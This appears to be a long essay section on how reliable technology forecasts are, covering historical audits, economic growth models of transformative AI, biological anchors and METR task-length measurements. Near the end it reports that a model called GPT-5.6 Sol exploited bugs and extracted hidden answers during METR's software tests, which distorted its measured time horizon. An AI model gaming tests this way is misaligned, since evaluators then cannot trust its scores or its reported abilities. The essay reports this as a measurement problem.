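Rutherford had good grounds for his view. Physicists then split atoms mostly by firing charged particles at them. The nucleus repels such particles, so nearly all of them missed, and the experiments used far more energy than they released. Szilard's idea relied on the neutron, an uncharged particle that James Chadwick had discovered the year before. If some element gave off two neutrons whenever it absorbed one, each reaction could set off two more. Eighty rounds of doubling would split nearly a kilogram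 of uranium, about the amount that split in the Hiroshima bomb.

But Szilard didn't know of any element that behaved this way. He suspected beryllium, partly because the published mass of helium was wrong, but beryllium can't sustain a chain reaction. The patent he filed in 1934 relied on heavier kinds of neutron that nobody had observed. Other physicists showed little interest, which was reasonable given what they knew. Chemists in Berlin didn't discover the reaction he needed, the splitting of uranium, until December 1938. Even then, according to If Anyone Builds It's *When Leo Szilard Saw the Future*, Enrico Fermi called a chain reaction a "remote possibility", which he told a colleague meant 10 percent. Fermi had produced one by the end of 1942.

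Szilard could work out what would follow if the right element existed, but not whether it existed or when somebody would find it, because that depended on facts about nature that nobody had measured. Rutherford made a different mistake. Anyone who says that something will never happen has to rule out every method, including methods not yet invented, which a law of nature can do but the failure of present methods can't.

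### Judging a revolution before it happens

A correct forecast that a technology will arrive doesn't show whether the technology will do more good than harm. Bostrom (2007) argues in *Technological revolutions* that this is hard to judge early on, partly because the long-term effects are unpredictable and partly because it is unclear how much anyone's choices can alter them. A technological revolution can also change culture, and perhaps human nature, so people may later judge it by values that it helped to form.

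*Nanoethics and Technological Revolutions* (2006) suggests imagining how our methods of assessment would have performed before earlier revolutions. When people took up farming about 11,000 years ago, their diet and quality of life got worse, at least at first. An assessor who looked only at living standards would have advised against farming and missed that denser populations would greatly speed up later invention. An assessor of Gutenberg's printing press in 1448 might have foreseen cheaper Bibles, but hardly the scientific revolution or the mass production of *Mein Kampf*. The essay recommends paying more attention to the further inventions that a technology makes possible and to the institutions that will make decisions about it. This is sensible, but an assessor who knows that the biggest effects will be indirect still doesn't know whether they will be good.

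Waiting for a technology's effects to appear can make it harder to control. In 1980 David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described this problem, now known as the Collingridge dilemma. Early on, people can still control a technology but know too little about its harms to justify doing so. By the time the harms are apparent, "control has become costly and slow" (quoted in Genus and Stirling, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*). *Social Control of Technological Risks* explains that control gets harder because people and institutions adapt to the technology and groups with an interest in keeping it resist change.

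Palmås, Benner and colleagues (2026) point out in *Technological Excellence Requires Human and Social Context* that, in several regions, companies and researchers had already decided which genetically modified crops to develop and how to sell them before public discussion began. The debate then polarized around risk and trust, when it might have been about what farming should be for.

The dilemma would be much less serious if people could forecast a technology's effects decades ahead.

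### Grading old forecasts

In 1967 Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener of the Hudson Institute, an American think tank, listed 100 technical innovations they considered "very likely" by the end of the century. For *What Can Past Technology Forecasts Tell Us About the Future?* (2002), Richard Albright asked a panel of technologists and futurists to grade the list. The panel judged fewer than half of the forecasts good and timely. If "very likely" means a chance of at least 80 percent, about 80 or more should have come true.

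The forecasts about computers and communications did best. Albright concludes that forecasters should look for lasting trends in underlying technologies, especially where falling costs let more people experiment, which sustains the trend. In *The future is not what it used to be*, the economist John Kay (1998) found a similar pattern. Someone who extrapolated the pace of change from before 1966 would have expected far more change than happened in materials, transport, medicines and ways of life, and too little only in electronics.

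Trends can also flatten, because growth that has a limit often follows an S-curve, which looks exponential at first. On the standard S-curve, the percentage shortfall from the exponential path equals the percentage of the limit reached. At 5 percent of the limit, the shortfall is only 5 percent, which ordinary noise in the data can easily hide. Forecasters therefore can't tell early on where the limit is, or whether there is one. *Making AI Inevitable* (Fisher and Severini, 2025) gives the example of Theodore Modis, who fitted an S-curve to internet use in 2005 and expected it to level off at about 72 percent of people. In the United States it has since reached about 92 percent.

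The largest audit, *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts* (Mullins 2018), assessed 769 forecasts about technology and other subjects. They came from 16 documents published between 1964 and 2000, and all were made at least ten years ahead. A forecast counted as a success if the event happened within 30 percent of the forecast period on either side of the predicted date. For example, a forecast made in 1990 for 2000 was a success if the event happened between 1997 and 2003.

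All the forecasting methods did better than uninformed guessing, and forecasts based on trends did better than those based on expert opinion. Economic forecasts were the least accurate. Events were as likely to happen earlier than predicted as later, so long-range forecasters in general don't seem to be biased towards optimism or caution.

Mullins also found that forecasts looking more than 20 years ahead did no worse than those looking ten years ahead. The scoring rule partly explains this, since a 10-year forecast could miss by only 3 years and still count as correct, while a 30-year forecast could miss by 9. An earlier study of technology forecasts by the same company found that those looking more than ten years ahead were less accurate than shorter ones. The sample may also make forecasters look more accurate than they are. Open Philanthropy, the foundation that paid for the study, chose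 the documents partly for their analytical rigour, and Mullins could verify only 57 percent of the usable forecasts.

Many old forecasts are too vague to score, and Open Philanthropy notes that even a precise one can't be checked if nobody still collects the relevant data. Vagueness also gives graders a lot of freedom. Dan Luu graded the records of several well-known futurists and put the inventor Ray Kurzweil's accuracy at 7 percent, while Kurzweil rated 78 percent of his own predictions entirely correct. They graded different lists of predictions, but much of the gap probably comes from how generously each of them read the predictions. Luu found that the futurists who did well had studied their subjects in detail, while Kurzweil tended to assume that exponential trends would continue.

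### Forecasts scored after 25 years

A better test needs exact questions, numerical probabilities and a long wait. *Long-range subjective-probability forecasts of slow-motion variables in world politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2024) scored forecasts that Philip Tetlock had collected in 1988 and 1997. Participants estimated the chance that particular countries would declare themselves nuclear powers within 5, 10 and 25 years. In 1997 they also estimated the chance that particular borders would change. The last questions resolved in 2022.

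The researchers used the Brier score, (f − x)², where f is the forecast probability and x is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A forecast of 90 percent scores 0.01 if the event happens and 0.81 if it doesn't, so lower scores are better. Somebody who always answers 50 percent scores 0.25. The last column of the table gives a harder standard, the score of somebody who knew in advance how often such changes would happen overall and gave that frequency every time.

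| Subject | Specialists | Other forecasters | Knowing only the overall frequency |
|---|---|---|---|
| New nuclear powers | 0.034 | 0.057 | 0.08 |
| Border changes | 0.097 | 0.092 | 0.13 |

Both groups beat that standard, which is impressive because nobody could have known the frequency at the time. Specialist knowledge helped with nuclear weapons but not with borders. Tetlock and colleagues also found that, as forecasts reached further ahead, errors about borders grew 2.5 times as fast as errors about nuclear weapons. A plausible explanation is that a bomb programme needs specialized equipment and years of work, so experts know what to look for, while a border can move because a government suddenly falls.

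The evidence is thin, though. Only 13 people took part in 1988 and 34 in 1997, and only three countries on the list, India, Pakistan and North Korea, became declared nuclear powers. A slightly different history could have changed the result. If Iran had built a bomb before 2022, the specialists' advantage would have been larger, but a nuclear war would have eliminated that advantage.

Participants could also answer only in steps of 10 percentage points, and 65 percent of their answers were zero. Someone who thought the chance was 4 percent had to give the same answer as someone who thought it was one in a million, which makes the method nearly useless for rare catastrophes. The nuclear questions were about the spread of a weapon that already existed. The study shows that a 25-year forecast can contain information, but it doesn't show that anyone can predict an invention.

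### Artificial intelligence as a test case

Early predictions about AI were much too optimistic. The scientists who proposed the field's founding workshop at Dartmouth College in 1956 thought that ten people could make a significant advance on at least one of its main problems in one summer. In 1957 Herbert Simon, one of the field's pioneers, predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years, but it took 40 years for a computer to beat the reigning champion in a match. In 1965 Simon wrote that within 20 years machines would be able to do any work a man could do, but by 1985 they were nowhere near it.

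More recent forecasts have often made the opposite mistake, predicting that advances would come later than they did. When Katja Grace and others surveyed AI researchers in 2016, the median estimate was that AI would be able to write high-school essays good enough for high marks by 2026. ChatGPT was writing passable ones by the end of 2022.

The best evidence comes from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, a 2022 contest between experts and superforecasters. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* scores the 38 questions that had resolved by mid-2025. Four were about how well AI would do on tests of ability. The table gives the probability each group assigned to what happened.

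| Test | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition problems) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

The median expert had expected the olympiad gold in 2030 and the median superforecaster in 2035, but it came in July 2025. The same rapid improvement in language models lay behind all four surprises, so they are weaker evidence of poor forecasting than four independent errors in the same direction would be. Even so, both groups were clearly too cautious, and the superforecasters were more so.

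The experts and superforecasters were cautious about some technologies but too optimistic about others. The experts expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024 and the superforecasters expected $4.50, but it cost $7.50. The two groups' median forecasts for the carbon dioxide that machines would remove from the air that year were 0.60 million and 0.32 million tonnes, but the machines removed 0.01 million. One possible reason for the difference is that better software can improve a test score within months, but cheaper hydrogen requires people to finance and build new plants.

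Across all 38 questions, the two groups were almost equally accurate. The typical individual did no better than simple formulas that extended the current trend or assumed no change. The median of everyone's forecasts was much more accurate, but still didn't beat the trend formula. The Forecasting Research Institute notes that the formulas had an advantage, because many questions were about slow-moving quantities or unlikely events that didn't happen. Even so, the result agrees with Mullins's finding that trend-based forecasts beat expert opinion.

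The most accurate forecasters did not agree about the risk of extinction, so their accuracy doesn't tell us whose estimate to trust. The correlations between short-term accuracy and beliefs about long-term risk were all close to zero. The superforecasters' bigger mistakes about AI therefore don't show that their low estimate of extinction risk is wrong, although they are a good reason to trust it less.

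The early and recent forecasts were also wrong about different things. Simon predicted general ability, while the tournament's AI questions were about scores on particular tests. A model can do well on a test long before it can replace the people who take it, so forecasters could underestimate how fast test scores will rise and still overestimate how fast AI will affect the economy.

### When a forecast helps to fulfil itself

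Forecasts about technology differ from forecasts about eclipses because people act on them. Fisher and Severini argue that confident predictions of transformative AI rest less on technical knowledge than on a view of history in which technology advances by its own momentum. They trace this view to the historian Henry Adams, who extrapolated from the growth of coal output and predicted in 1909 that progress would resemble "a straight line to infinity" by 2025. Kurzweil has called the merger of human and machine intelligence our "destiny".

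Fisher and Severini warn that believing human-level AI is inevitable encourages a race. A company that thinks such AI is coming whatever it does has a strong reason to build it first. Its rivals see this and hurry too. If human-level AI does become inevitable, they write, it will be largely because enough powerful competitors believed it was.

The American atomic bomb programme began out of fear that Germany would build a bomb first, but the German effort turned out to be far behind. A forecast can also help prevent what it predicts. In 1963 President Kennedy warned that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s. Governments negotiated the non-proliferation treaty a few years later, and only nine countries have nuclear weapons today. Kennedy's warning doesn't fully explain this outcome, but the spread of nuclear weapons was evidently not inevitable.

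The critique is about what causes technological change, and it doesn't show that the forecasts are wrong. A self-fulfilling forecast still comes true, so anyone deciding whether to prepare for powerful AI should take the race into account. Fisher and Severini also complain that the surveys Bostrom used in 2014 probably attracted people who already took human-level AI seriously. The more recent survey had a response rate of 31 percent, and about 68 percent of respondents came from conferences that the pollsters ran. Such a bias would tend to make forecasts too early, but the forecasts for the essays, the three tests and the olympiad were too late.

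Those underestimates don't refute the critique either, because belief in AI's future attracted enormous investment after 2022, which helped produce the results that surprised the forecasters. The critique is most convincing about a technology's effects once it works. Palmås and colleagues cite historical research showing that who gains and loses from a technology depends heavily on laws and institutions. Anyone who says AI will make most people poorer, or richer, is therefore treating the result of political choices as a fact about the technology.

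### Dangers are easier to foresee than dates

Foresight has done best where physics or a steady trend limits what can happen. H. G. Wells described atomic bombs in his 1914 novel *The World Set Free* because scientists had already shown that radioactive atoms store enormous amounts of energy. He could foresee the weapon without knowing how to release that energy quickly. Leo Szilard read the book in 1932, which is why he recognized the danger in his own idea of a nuclear chain reaction and assigned his patent to the British Admiralty to keep it secret. Open Philanthropy's *How accurate do long-range (≥10yr) forecasts tend to be* quotes a 1980 forecast that the world would have 6.35 billion people in 2000, when the true figure was about 6.1 billion. Populations change slowly, and many of the people alive in 2000 had already been born by 1980.

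Dates are much harder to predict, even for something everyone knows is possible. The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in August 1949, five years earlier than the Americans had estimated, according to the Hoover Institution. By then the Americans had proved that a bomb would work and had published a general account of how they made theirs, so only the timing was in doubt.

Social effects may be even harder to forecast, since they depend on what people turn out to want. The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *The Technological Revolution* (2008) recounts that Edison, who did more than anyone to bring electric light into use, was convinced that it had to run on direct current, but alternating current prevailed. Kay noted in 1998 that fully automated shops, another prediction from the 1960s, had become technically feasible but customers didn't want them.

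Collingridge responded to his own dilemma by advising societies to depend less on prediction, keep several technical options open, and prefer technologies whose mistakes are easy to correct, such as many small power plants instead of a few huge ones. This is good advice when mistakes appear gradually and can be reversed. It offers little protection against something like Bostrom's easy nukes, because nobody can withdraw a recipe once it is public. People have to prepare for dangers of that kind once they know they are possible and would be terrible, without waiting for a reliable forecast of when they will arrive.

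## The argument from economic growth for expecting transformative AI

Trend-based forecasts have a better record than expert opinion, and the longest economic trend anyone has tried to measure starts before farming. World output took roughly 900 years to double in the farming era, but it doubled between 2000 and 2019. Some researchers see this acceleration as a reason to expect transformative AI, regardless of what any particular AI system can do.

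According to this argument, for most of history a bigger economy fed more people, more people had more ideas, and better ideas made the economy grow further. This feedback loop broke when richer families began to have fewer children. Machines that can do research would restore it, because a richer economy can build more of them.

### Ever shorter doublings

In exponential growth, every doubling takes the same time. World output seems to have grown faster than that. Suppose the first doubling takes 1,000 years and each later one takes 70 percent as long as the one before. Infinitely many doublings would then take a total of 1,000 × (1 + 0.7 + 0.7² + …) = 1,000/(1 − 0.7), or about 3,300 years, so output would become infinite by a definite date.

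In 1960 Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted a curve of this kind to world population and calculated, partly as a joke, that the population would become infinite on Friday 13 November 2026. That day has passed, and a little over 8 billion people are alive. Population growth peaked at 2.1 percent a year in 1968 and had halved by 2020.

Growth in economic output has slowed less than population growth. *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (Roodman 2020) fits a model to estimates of world output from 10,000 BCE to 2019. In the model, the growth rate is proportional to y^B, where y is output, and random shocks represent events like the Black Death. Growth is exponential if B is zero, and the growth rate rises with output if B is positive. In a comment on Ben Garfinkel's review *Does economic history point toward a singularity?*, Roodman puts B at about 0.55. Each doubling of output then raises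 the growth rate by 46 percent, so the next doubling takes 68 percent as long. The model's median date for infinite output is 2047, give or take 16 years. *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate* (Roodman 2026) gives the same median year.

Roodman takes the prediction of infinite output as a sign that the model stops working at some point, and that long-run growth may be unstable. When he adds natural resources that the economy can use up to the model, the explosion turns into a collapse.

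The model also fits recent history badly. Output in 1820, 1870 and 1913 was much higher than the model would have predicted from earlier data, and growth since 1990 has been slower. Without the random shocks, output in the model reaches infinity after 1/(B × the growth rate) years. For that to happen in 2047, the world economy would have had to be growing at about 6.5 percent a year in 2019. A doubling in 19 years is only about 3.7 percent a year, which would move the date to around 2069.

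*Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (Hanson 1998) explains the same history as a few sudden changes in the speed of growth. The estimates below come from the May 2000 revision.

| Growth mode | Time for output to double | When it began to dominate |
|---|---|---|
| Hunting | 224,000 years | 2 million BCE |
| Farming | 909 years | about 4900 BCE |
| Industry | 6.3 years | about 2020 |

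Each mode is more than a hundred times faster than the one before. If a new mode sped up growth by a similar factor, world output would double every one to two weeks. Hanson's dates for its arrival range from 1976 to 2120, depending on how he measures the length of earlier modes. Using only data from before 1900 hardly changed his estimate of industry's doubling time, but it moved the date when industry would dominate from 2020 to 2060. However, his estimated doubling time of 6.3 years implies growth of over 11 percent a year, and the world economy has moved no closer to that since 2000.

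Both models depend on very weak evidence about the distant past. Roodman's series begins with 4 million people who each produce $400 a year, roughly a subsistence income, so his early figures for output are guesses about population. He quotes a standard source of population estimates, which says its numbers weren't just pulled out of the sky and then adds, "Well, not often." Garfinkel suspects that growth before the industrial revolution followed no simple pattern. Roodman accepts that growth may have accelerated in separate episodes, all of which may be behind us.

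The data aren't sufficient to determine whether growth accelerated smoothly or in jumps. Cold Takes' *A note on historical economic growth* makes the more modest claim that growth has clearly been much faster since the industrial revolution than in any earlier period. Whether growth will speed up again depends on what caused the earlier acceleration.

### People, ideas and machines

Economists often describe invention with the equation

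dA/dt = A^φ × R^λ.

A is the level of technology and R is research effort. Past discoveries make new ones easier if φ is positive and harder if it is negative. When λ is below 1, doubling the number of researchers less than doubles progress, for example because some of them duplicate each other's work.

Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate of technology, R^λ/A^(1−φ). If φ is below 1, the denominator grows as technology advances, so research effort has to keep growing to maintain the same growth rate. If R grows at a steady rate n, technology settles at a growth rate of λn/(1 − φ). Steady growth in the number of researchers therefore produces steady rather than accelerating economic growth.

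Ideas seem to be getting harder to find. Nicholas Bloom and colleagues (2020) estimated that it took 18 times as many researchers to keep improving computer chips at the usual pace as it had in the early 1970s. *Past Automation and Future A.I* (Jones and Tonetti 2026) draws on that research to set λ at 1 and φ at −2. With those values, each time technology doubles, it takes eight times as much research to keep progress at the same rate, so the number of researchers must grow by 3 percent a year for technology to grow by 1 percent.

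The result changes when output determines research effort. Suppose R rises in proportion to A, with λ at 1 and φ at 0.5. The growth rate is then proportional to A^0.5, so each doubling of technology takes about 71 percent as long as the last, which is close to the pattern in the earlier example. In general, growth accelerates under this assumption if φ + λ is above 1. With φ at −2, the feedback would be much too weak to accelerate growth, and each doubling would take four times as long as the last.

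Before about 1900, higher output increased research effort through population, since more food meant more people. Michael Kremer (1993) found some support for this in geography. Rising seas at the end of the last ice age separated several populations. By 1500 the Old World, which had the most people, had the most advanced technology, followed by the Americas, Australia and Tasmania. That is the order the theory predicts, although larger regions also had more plants and animals to domesticate.

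The link between output and population then broke. Tom Davidson argues in *Some thoughts on David Roodman's model of economic growth* that standard theory can therefore explain both the long acceleration and the steady growth of rich countries since about 1880. This strengthens the argument, which doesn't have to treat the past century as an unexplained exception.

AI could restore the link, because people can build computers much faster than they can raise and educate children. 80,000 Hours' *How AI could create the world's biggest problems* suggests that companies might run anywhere from thousands to hundreds of millions of copies of an AI that could replace a human engineer.

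If machines could also do all the work in factories and mines, growth would depend much less on φ. An automated industry that took five years to build a copy of itself would double every five years, growing about 15 percent a year, even if nobody discovered anything. Any discovery that shortened the five years would make it grow faster. Trammell and Korinek conclude that fully automating production would dramatically raise growth, while automating research alone might not.

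### Models of an economy with advanced AI

Davidson's *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* (2021) brought these arguments together. He defined explosive growth as more than 30 percent a year, at which world output doubles in under three years, and asked whether it could happen by 2100. He found that ordinary growth models usually predict it if machines can replace workers very effectively. He also argued that people who distrust all the models should still give explosive growth some probability, because growth has sped up greatly before and nobody fully understands why.

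The 2021 analysis left open how quickly such machines would arrive and what investors would pay for them. Newer models, such as Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025), include both. In *GATE*, investment buys computing power and research, more computing power lets AI do more tasks, and the extra output pays for more investment. A planner like the one in Aschenbrenner and Trammell's model decides how much to invest. In the model, growth reaches 2 to 20 times its usual 3 percent a year while automation is under way.

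Potlogea and Ho (2025), in *AI and explosive growth redux*, report that growth in the GATE model can exceed 20 percent a year when AI can do only 30 percent of tasks. Growth above 30 percent requires AI to do about 50 to 70 percent of tasks. They then tried to slow growth by assuming that AI companies capture only part of the benefit they create, investors are unsure how much AI can automate, and displaced workers can't move to other tasks. Growth still reached 12 percent a year with 40 percent of tasks automated.

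These results depend on some assumptions that favor fast growth. In GATE, enough computing power eventually automates every task, and AI can do physical work without robots. The planner also invests far more than people do in reality, putting $25 trillion into AI in 2025, and Potlogea and Ho don't know exactly why the gap is so large. With the default settings, the world economy grows 23 percent in 2027, which they call extremely unlikely. But GATE leaves out progress in technologies other than AI, and including it would make growth faster.

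Other models give similarly dramatic results. *Forecasts of AI growth extended* (2025) summarizes one by Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh, in which AI automates all work within 20 years. Growth rises to about 18 percent a year, while wages fall by around 85 percent because workers compete with cheap machines. Growiec and Prettner expect growth to approach the rate at which people accumulate computing power, which they put at 20 to 30 percent a year.

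Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, study how progress in one field of research helps others. Better software helps people design better chips, for example, and higher output pays for more research in both. Growth explodes if these two kinds of feedback together outweigh the increasing difficulty of finding ideas. In a simple simulation, AI does all software research but only 5 percent of the work in other sectors, and output becomes infinite within six years. This result depends on strong feedback between fields, but not on AI that can do everything.

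### Weak links

If a car factory has unlimited engines but only a thousand sets of brakes, it can finish only a thousand cars. Jones and Tonetti think the whole economy works somewhat like this. Machines may become extraordinarily good at most tasks, but the remaining tasks, which Jones and Tonetti call "weak links", would still limit total output.

The strength of this effect depends on the elasticity of substitution, σ, which measures how easily more of one task can make up for less of another. If σ is below 1, every task is essential. Suppose AI becomes infinitely productive at tasks that make up a share s of the economy's costs, while everything else stays the same. Output is then multiplied by

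(1/(1 − s))^(σ/(1 − σ)).

Software accounts for about 2 percent of US GDP, and Jones and Tonetti roughly estimate the share for all cognitive work at one third. The table shows the results of their formula for both shares, and for an economy in which only 5 percent of costs go to tasks that AI can't do.

| Elasticity, σ | Software (2%) | Cognitive work (33%) | Nearly everything (95%) |
|---|---|---|---|
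| 0.3 | 1.01 times | 1.2 times | 3.6 times |
| 0.5 | 1.02 times | 1.5 times | 20 times |
| 0.6 | 1.03 times | 1.8 times | 89 times |
| 0.75 | 1.06 times | 3.4 times | 8,000 times |

Jones and Tonetti set the elasticity of substitution between tasks at 0.3, while GATE's default is equivalent to about 0.6. The difference matters little if AI automates only software, but it matters enormously if AI automates nearly everything. The gains from automation are also one-time. If people must always do some essential tasks, growth eventually slows to the rate at which people get better at them, which Jones and Tonetti assume is 0.5 percent a year.

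The economists also simulate an economy that keeps automating more tasks. If machines improve as they have across American business since 1950, growth reaches only 2.5 percent a year by 2075, and incomes in 2060 are 13 percent higher than on the present trend. If machines everywhere improve as fast as they have in the computer industry, income becomes infinite shortly before 2060, unless some tasks always need people. Weak links delay the explosion in this model but don't necessarily prevent it.

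The measurements behind these simulations are shaky. Jones and Tonetti asked ChatGPT which tasks each industry had automated and when. They estimate that machines in American business have improved at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people, but that figure falls to 0.1 if automation actually happened half as fast as ChatGPT reported. They also warn that the numbers in their draft may change.

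Small differences in the strength of the feedback also matter. Jones and Tonetti combine the feedback into a single number, Φ. When Φ is below 1 and a dwindling share of tasks still needs people, long-run growth is Φn/(1 − Φ), where n is population growth. If n is 1 percent and Φ is 0.95, their estimate for American business, long-run growth is 19 percent a year, although the economy would take a very long time to reach that rate. If Φ were 0.90, the rate would be 9 percent, and if Φ were above 1, growth would explode. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The limits to explosive growth* criticizes Davidson's 2021 analysis and similar work for this kind of sensitivity, since returns only slightly below the threshold eventually bring growth back to an ordinary path. This is a strong objection to predictions of infinite output, but a weaker one to predictions of several decades of very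 fast growth.

Weak links also affect risk. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, Jones (2026) points out that people must automate nearly all the links to get the largest gains, but an attacker may need to break only one. Someone could use AI to hack the financial system long before AI made the economy grow much faster.

### Experiments, energy and adoption

Research is also limited by its slowest steps. If a new drug takes ten years to develop and clinical trials take five of them, AI that did everything else instantly would only halve the time. The economist Benjamin Jones (2025) argues that the benefit in any field depends on how much of the research AI can do, how well it does that part, and how much the remaining work limits progress. Progress in software should speed up more than progress in medicine, because programmers can test most changes in minutes.

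The idea equation also sets no limit on how many researchers can usefully work at once. With λ at 0.5, a million times as many researchers would always make progress a thousand times faster. In Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, Philip Trammell argues that this is implausible because a research problem has only so many useful parts to divide among researchers, and many discoveries depend on earlier ones. He still thinks automating research would probably cause a technological explosion, but he considers the usual evidence for this weaker than it looks.

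Physical limits also matter. Growiec and Prettner list energy, electricity grids, cooling and the difficulty of making chips smaller. They expect investment to overcome some of these limits, and assume in their model that energy won't hold back growth. That may be right over decades, but energy shortages could slow growth before then, because power stations take years to build while a company can copy software in seconds.

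Adoption may be slower still. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that AI methods can be invented quickly, while building useful products and getting people to change how they work take decades. Factory owners, for example, gained little from electricity until they replaced one central steam engine with many small motors and rearranged their buildings and staff around them. Narayanan and Kapoor expect people to be especially cautious about adopting AI where mistakes could kill. They also note that about 40 percent of American adults were using generative AI in August 2024, but for at most 3.5 percent of working hours.

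By "normal" they mean something like electricity or the internet, so they do expect large changes. They differ most sharply from the growth argument in expecting AI to remain a tool that organizations adopt at human speed. In a joint article in November 2025, they and the team behind the *AI 2027* scenario agreed that AI would be a normal technology until much stronger general AI existed, and that such AI would not be normal if people built and deployed it soon. The two groups disagreed about how likely that was.

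Slow adoption of AI in hospitals and law firms doesn't rule out a fast feedback loop inside AI companies, which can use their own systems immediately and have a strong incentive to do so. But to transform the wider economy, the results would still have to pass through factories, laboratories and governments.

### What the economic data show in late 2026

AI Frontiers' *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy* (2026) finds that economists and AI researchers expect AI to add anywhere from 0.1 to 30 percent to yearly growth over the next decade. By 2035, the highest and lowest forecasts differ by close to a quadrillion dollars.

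So far, growth looks much closer to the low forecasts. The world economy is still growing by a few percent a year, and Growiec and Prettner wrote in April 2026 that the transformative economic effects were yet to come. The clearest change is in investment. Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI* reported in June 2026 that the AI boom had doubled computing infrastructure's share of US GDP. But building a data centre adds to GDP whether or not the AI it runs ever raises productivity, so the increase mainly reflects what investors expect.

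Weak early productivity figures don't show that a technology will disappoint. In 1987 the economist Robert Solow joked that the computer age was visible everywhere except in the productivity statistics. American productivity growth roughly doubled in the late 1990s, to about 3 percent a year, before falling back in the mid-2000s. Companies often have to spend years retraining staff and changing how they work before a new technology raises productivity, which can even fall in the meantime.

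GDP may also be a poor early warning. In Jones and Tonetti's simulation of American business, growth follows almost the same path for 75 years whether machines eventually take over every task or people must always do some of them. The difference would appear in national accounts too late to be useful as a forecast. Evidence about which research tasks AI can already do without people should come much sooner.

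## The evidence from AI systems, and forecasts of when

Growth models can show what might happen once machines do research, but not when they will be able to. Forecasters have tried to estimate the date by comparing computers with the brain, measuring the length of tasks AI can finish, and simulating what happens as AI takes over AI research.

### Comparing computers with the brain

In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, then at Open Philanthropy, tried to estimate how much computation it would take to train a transformative AI system. She used biology as a guide, a method that became known as "biological anchors". She assumed that a human brain does the equivalent of roughly 10^15 basic operations a second. A person has lived for about 10^9 seconds by the age of 30, so repeating one lifetime's learning might take 10^24 operations. At the other extreme, training might have to repeat all the work that evolution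 did to produce the brain, which she put at about 10^41 operations. She gave some weight to both figures and to several in between.

Cotra then forecast how quickly chips would get cheaper, how quickly better algorithms would reduce the computation needed, and how much a company would spend on one training run. In her model, transformative AI becomes likely when companies can afford the computation it requires. Her median date was about 2050, and in 2022 she moved it to about 2040.

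Her estimate of the requirement is the weakest part of the forecast, since her lowest and highest figures differ by a factor of 10^17. If the affordable amount of computation grows tenfold every two years, raising the requirement by a factor of 10,000 delays the date by eight years. GPT-4, released in 2023, probably took more than ten times the computation of the lifetime anchor, and it didn't transform the economy. The low end was therefore too low, at least for the algorithms of that time, but we can infer little from this about how much more computation is needed.

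### How long a task can AI finish?

Most recent forecasts start from what AI systems can already do. METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, gives AI models software tasks and compares their success with the time that skilled people need. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the method. METR pays professionals to do many of the tasks, runs each model six times on every task, and fits a curve to the results. One way to write the curve is

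P = 1/(1 + (t/h)^β),

where P is the chance of success, t is the time a person needs, and β is how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The last term, h, is the 50 percent time horizon, meaning the task length at which the model should succeed half the time. It measures difficulty, not how long the model works, and models are usually several times faster than people on tasks they complete.

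The horizon shrinks quickly as the required success rate rises. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* (2026) reports METR's estimates for the best public models of early 2026 as about 12 hours at 50 percent success and 1.5 hours at 80 percent. These figures imply a β of about two-thirds. On the same curve, a model would succeed 99 percent of the time only on tasks that take a person less than a minute. METR doesn't have enough short tasks to check whether the curve holds at that length.

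METR (2026) enlarged its collection from 170 to 228 tasks and calculated how fast the horizon was growing. A forecaster can turn this rate into a date by choosing a task length that seems important and counting the doublings needed to reach it. Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, had a horizon of about 5.3 hours, so a month of full-time work (167 hours) was five doublings away.

| Period used for the trend | Time for the horizon to double | Horizon reaches one month of work |
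|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | July 2028 |
| Since 2023 | 131 days | September 2027 |
| Since 2024 | 89 days | February 2027 |

The faster trend might not last. *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post, argues that some of the recent growth came from companies moving computing power into reinforcement learning, which trains models by rewarding success. Once reinforcement learning takes up a large share of computing power, that share can't keep growing as fast, so the post predicts a slowdown in 2026 or 2027.

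The three dates in the table fall within a year and a half of one another, so choosing a trend is a smaller problem than working out what a one-month horizon would mean. METR's tasks come with complete instructions and an automatic score, and METR compares its human times to those of a new hire or freelancer who doesn't know the project. Real jobs involve colleagues, history and goals that nobody has written down. METR's *Notes* summarize a study in which software maintainers would have rejected about half of the AI-written changes that had passed a benchmark's automatic tests. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* complained in 2025 that people were treating the trend as proof that AI would replace most workers within five years, although the tasks covered only a narrow kind of work.

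The measurements are also becoming unreliable at the longest time horizons. METR timed people on only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more and estimated how long the others take, and it considers any horizon above 16 hours unreliable. Claude Mythos Preview reached that limit in the spring of 2026. At that time, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests*, only five tasks in the collection were that long.

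Cheating also makes time horizons harder to measure. When METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June, the model exploited bugs and extracted hidden answers more often than any public model METR had tested in the same way. Its time horizon was 11.3 hours if METR counted the cheating attempts as failures, 71 hours if it excluded them, and over 270 hours if it counted them as successes. METR trusts none of these figures. By November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) had concluded in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities relevant to AI research were also getting harder to measure.

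### Simulating the automation of AI research

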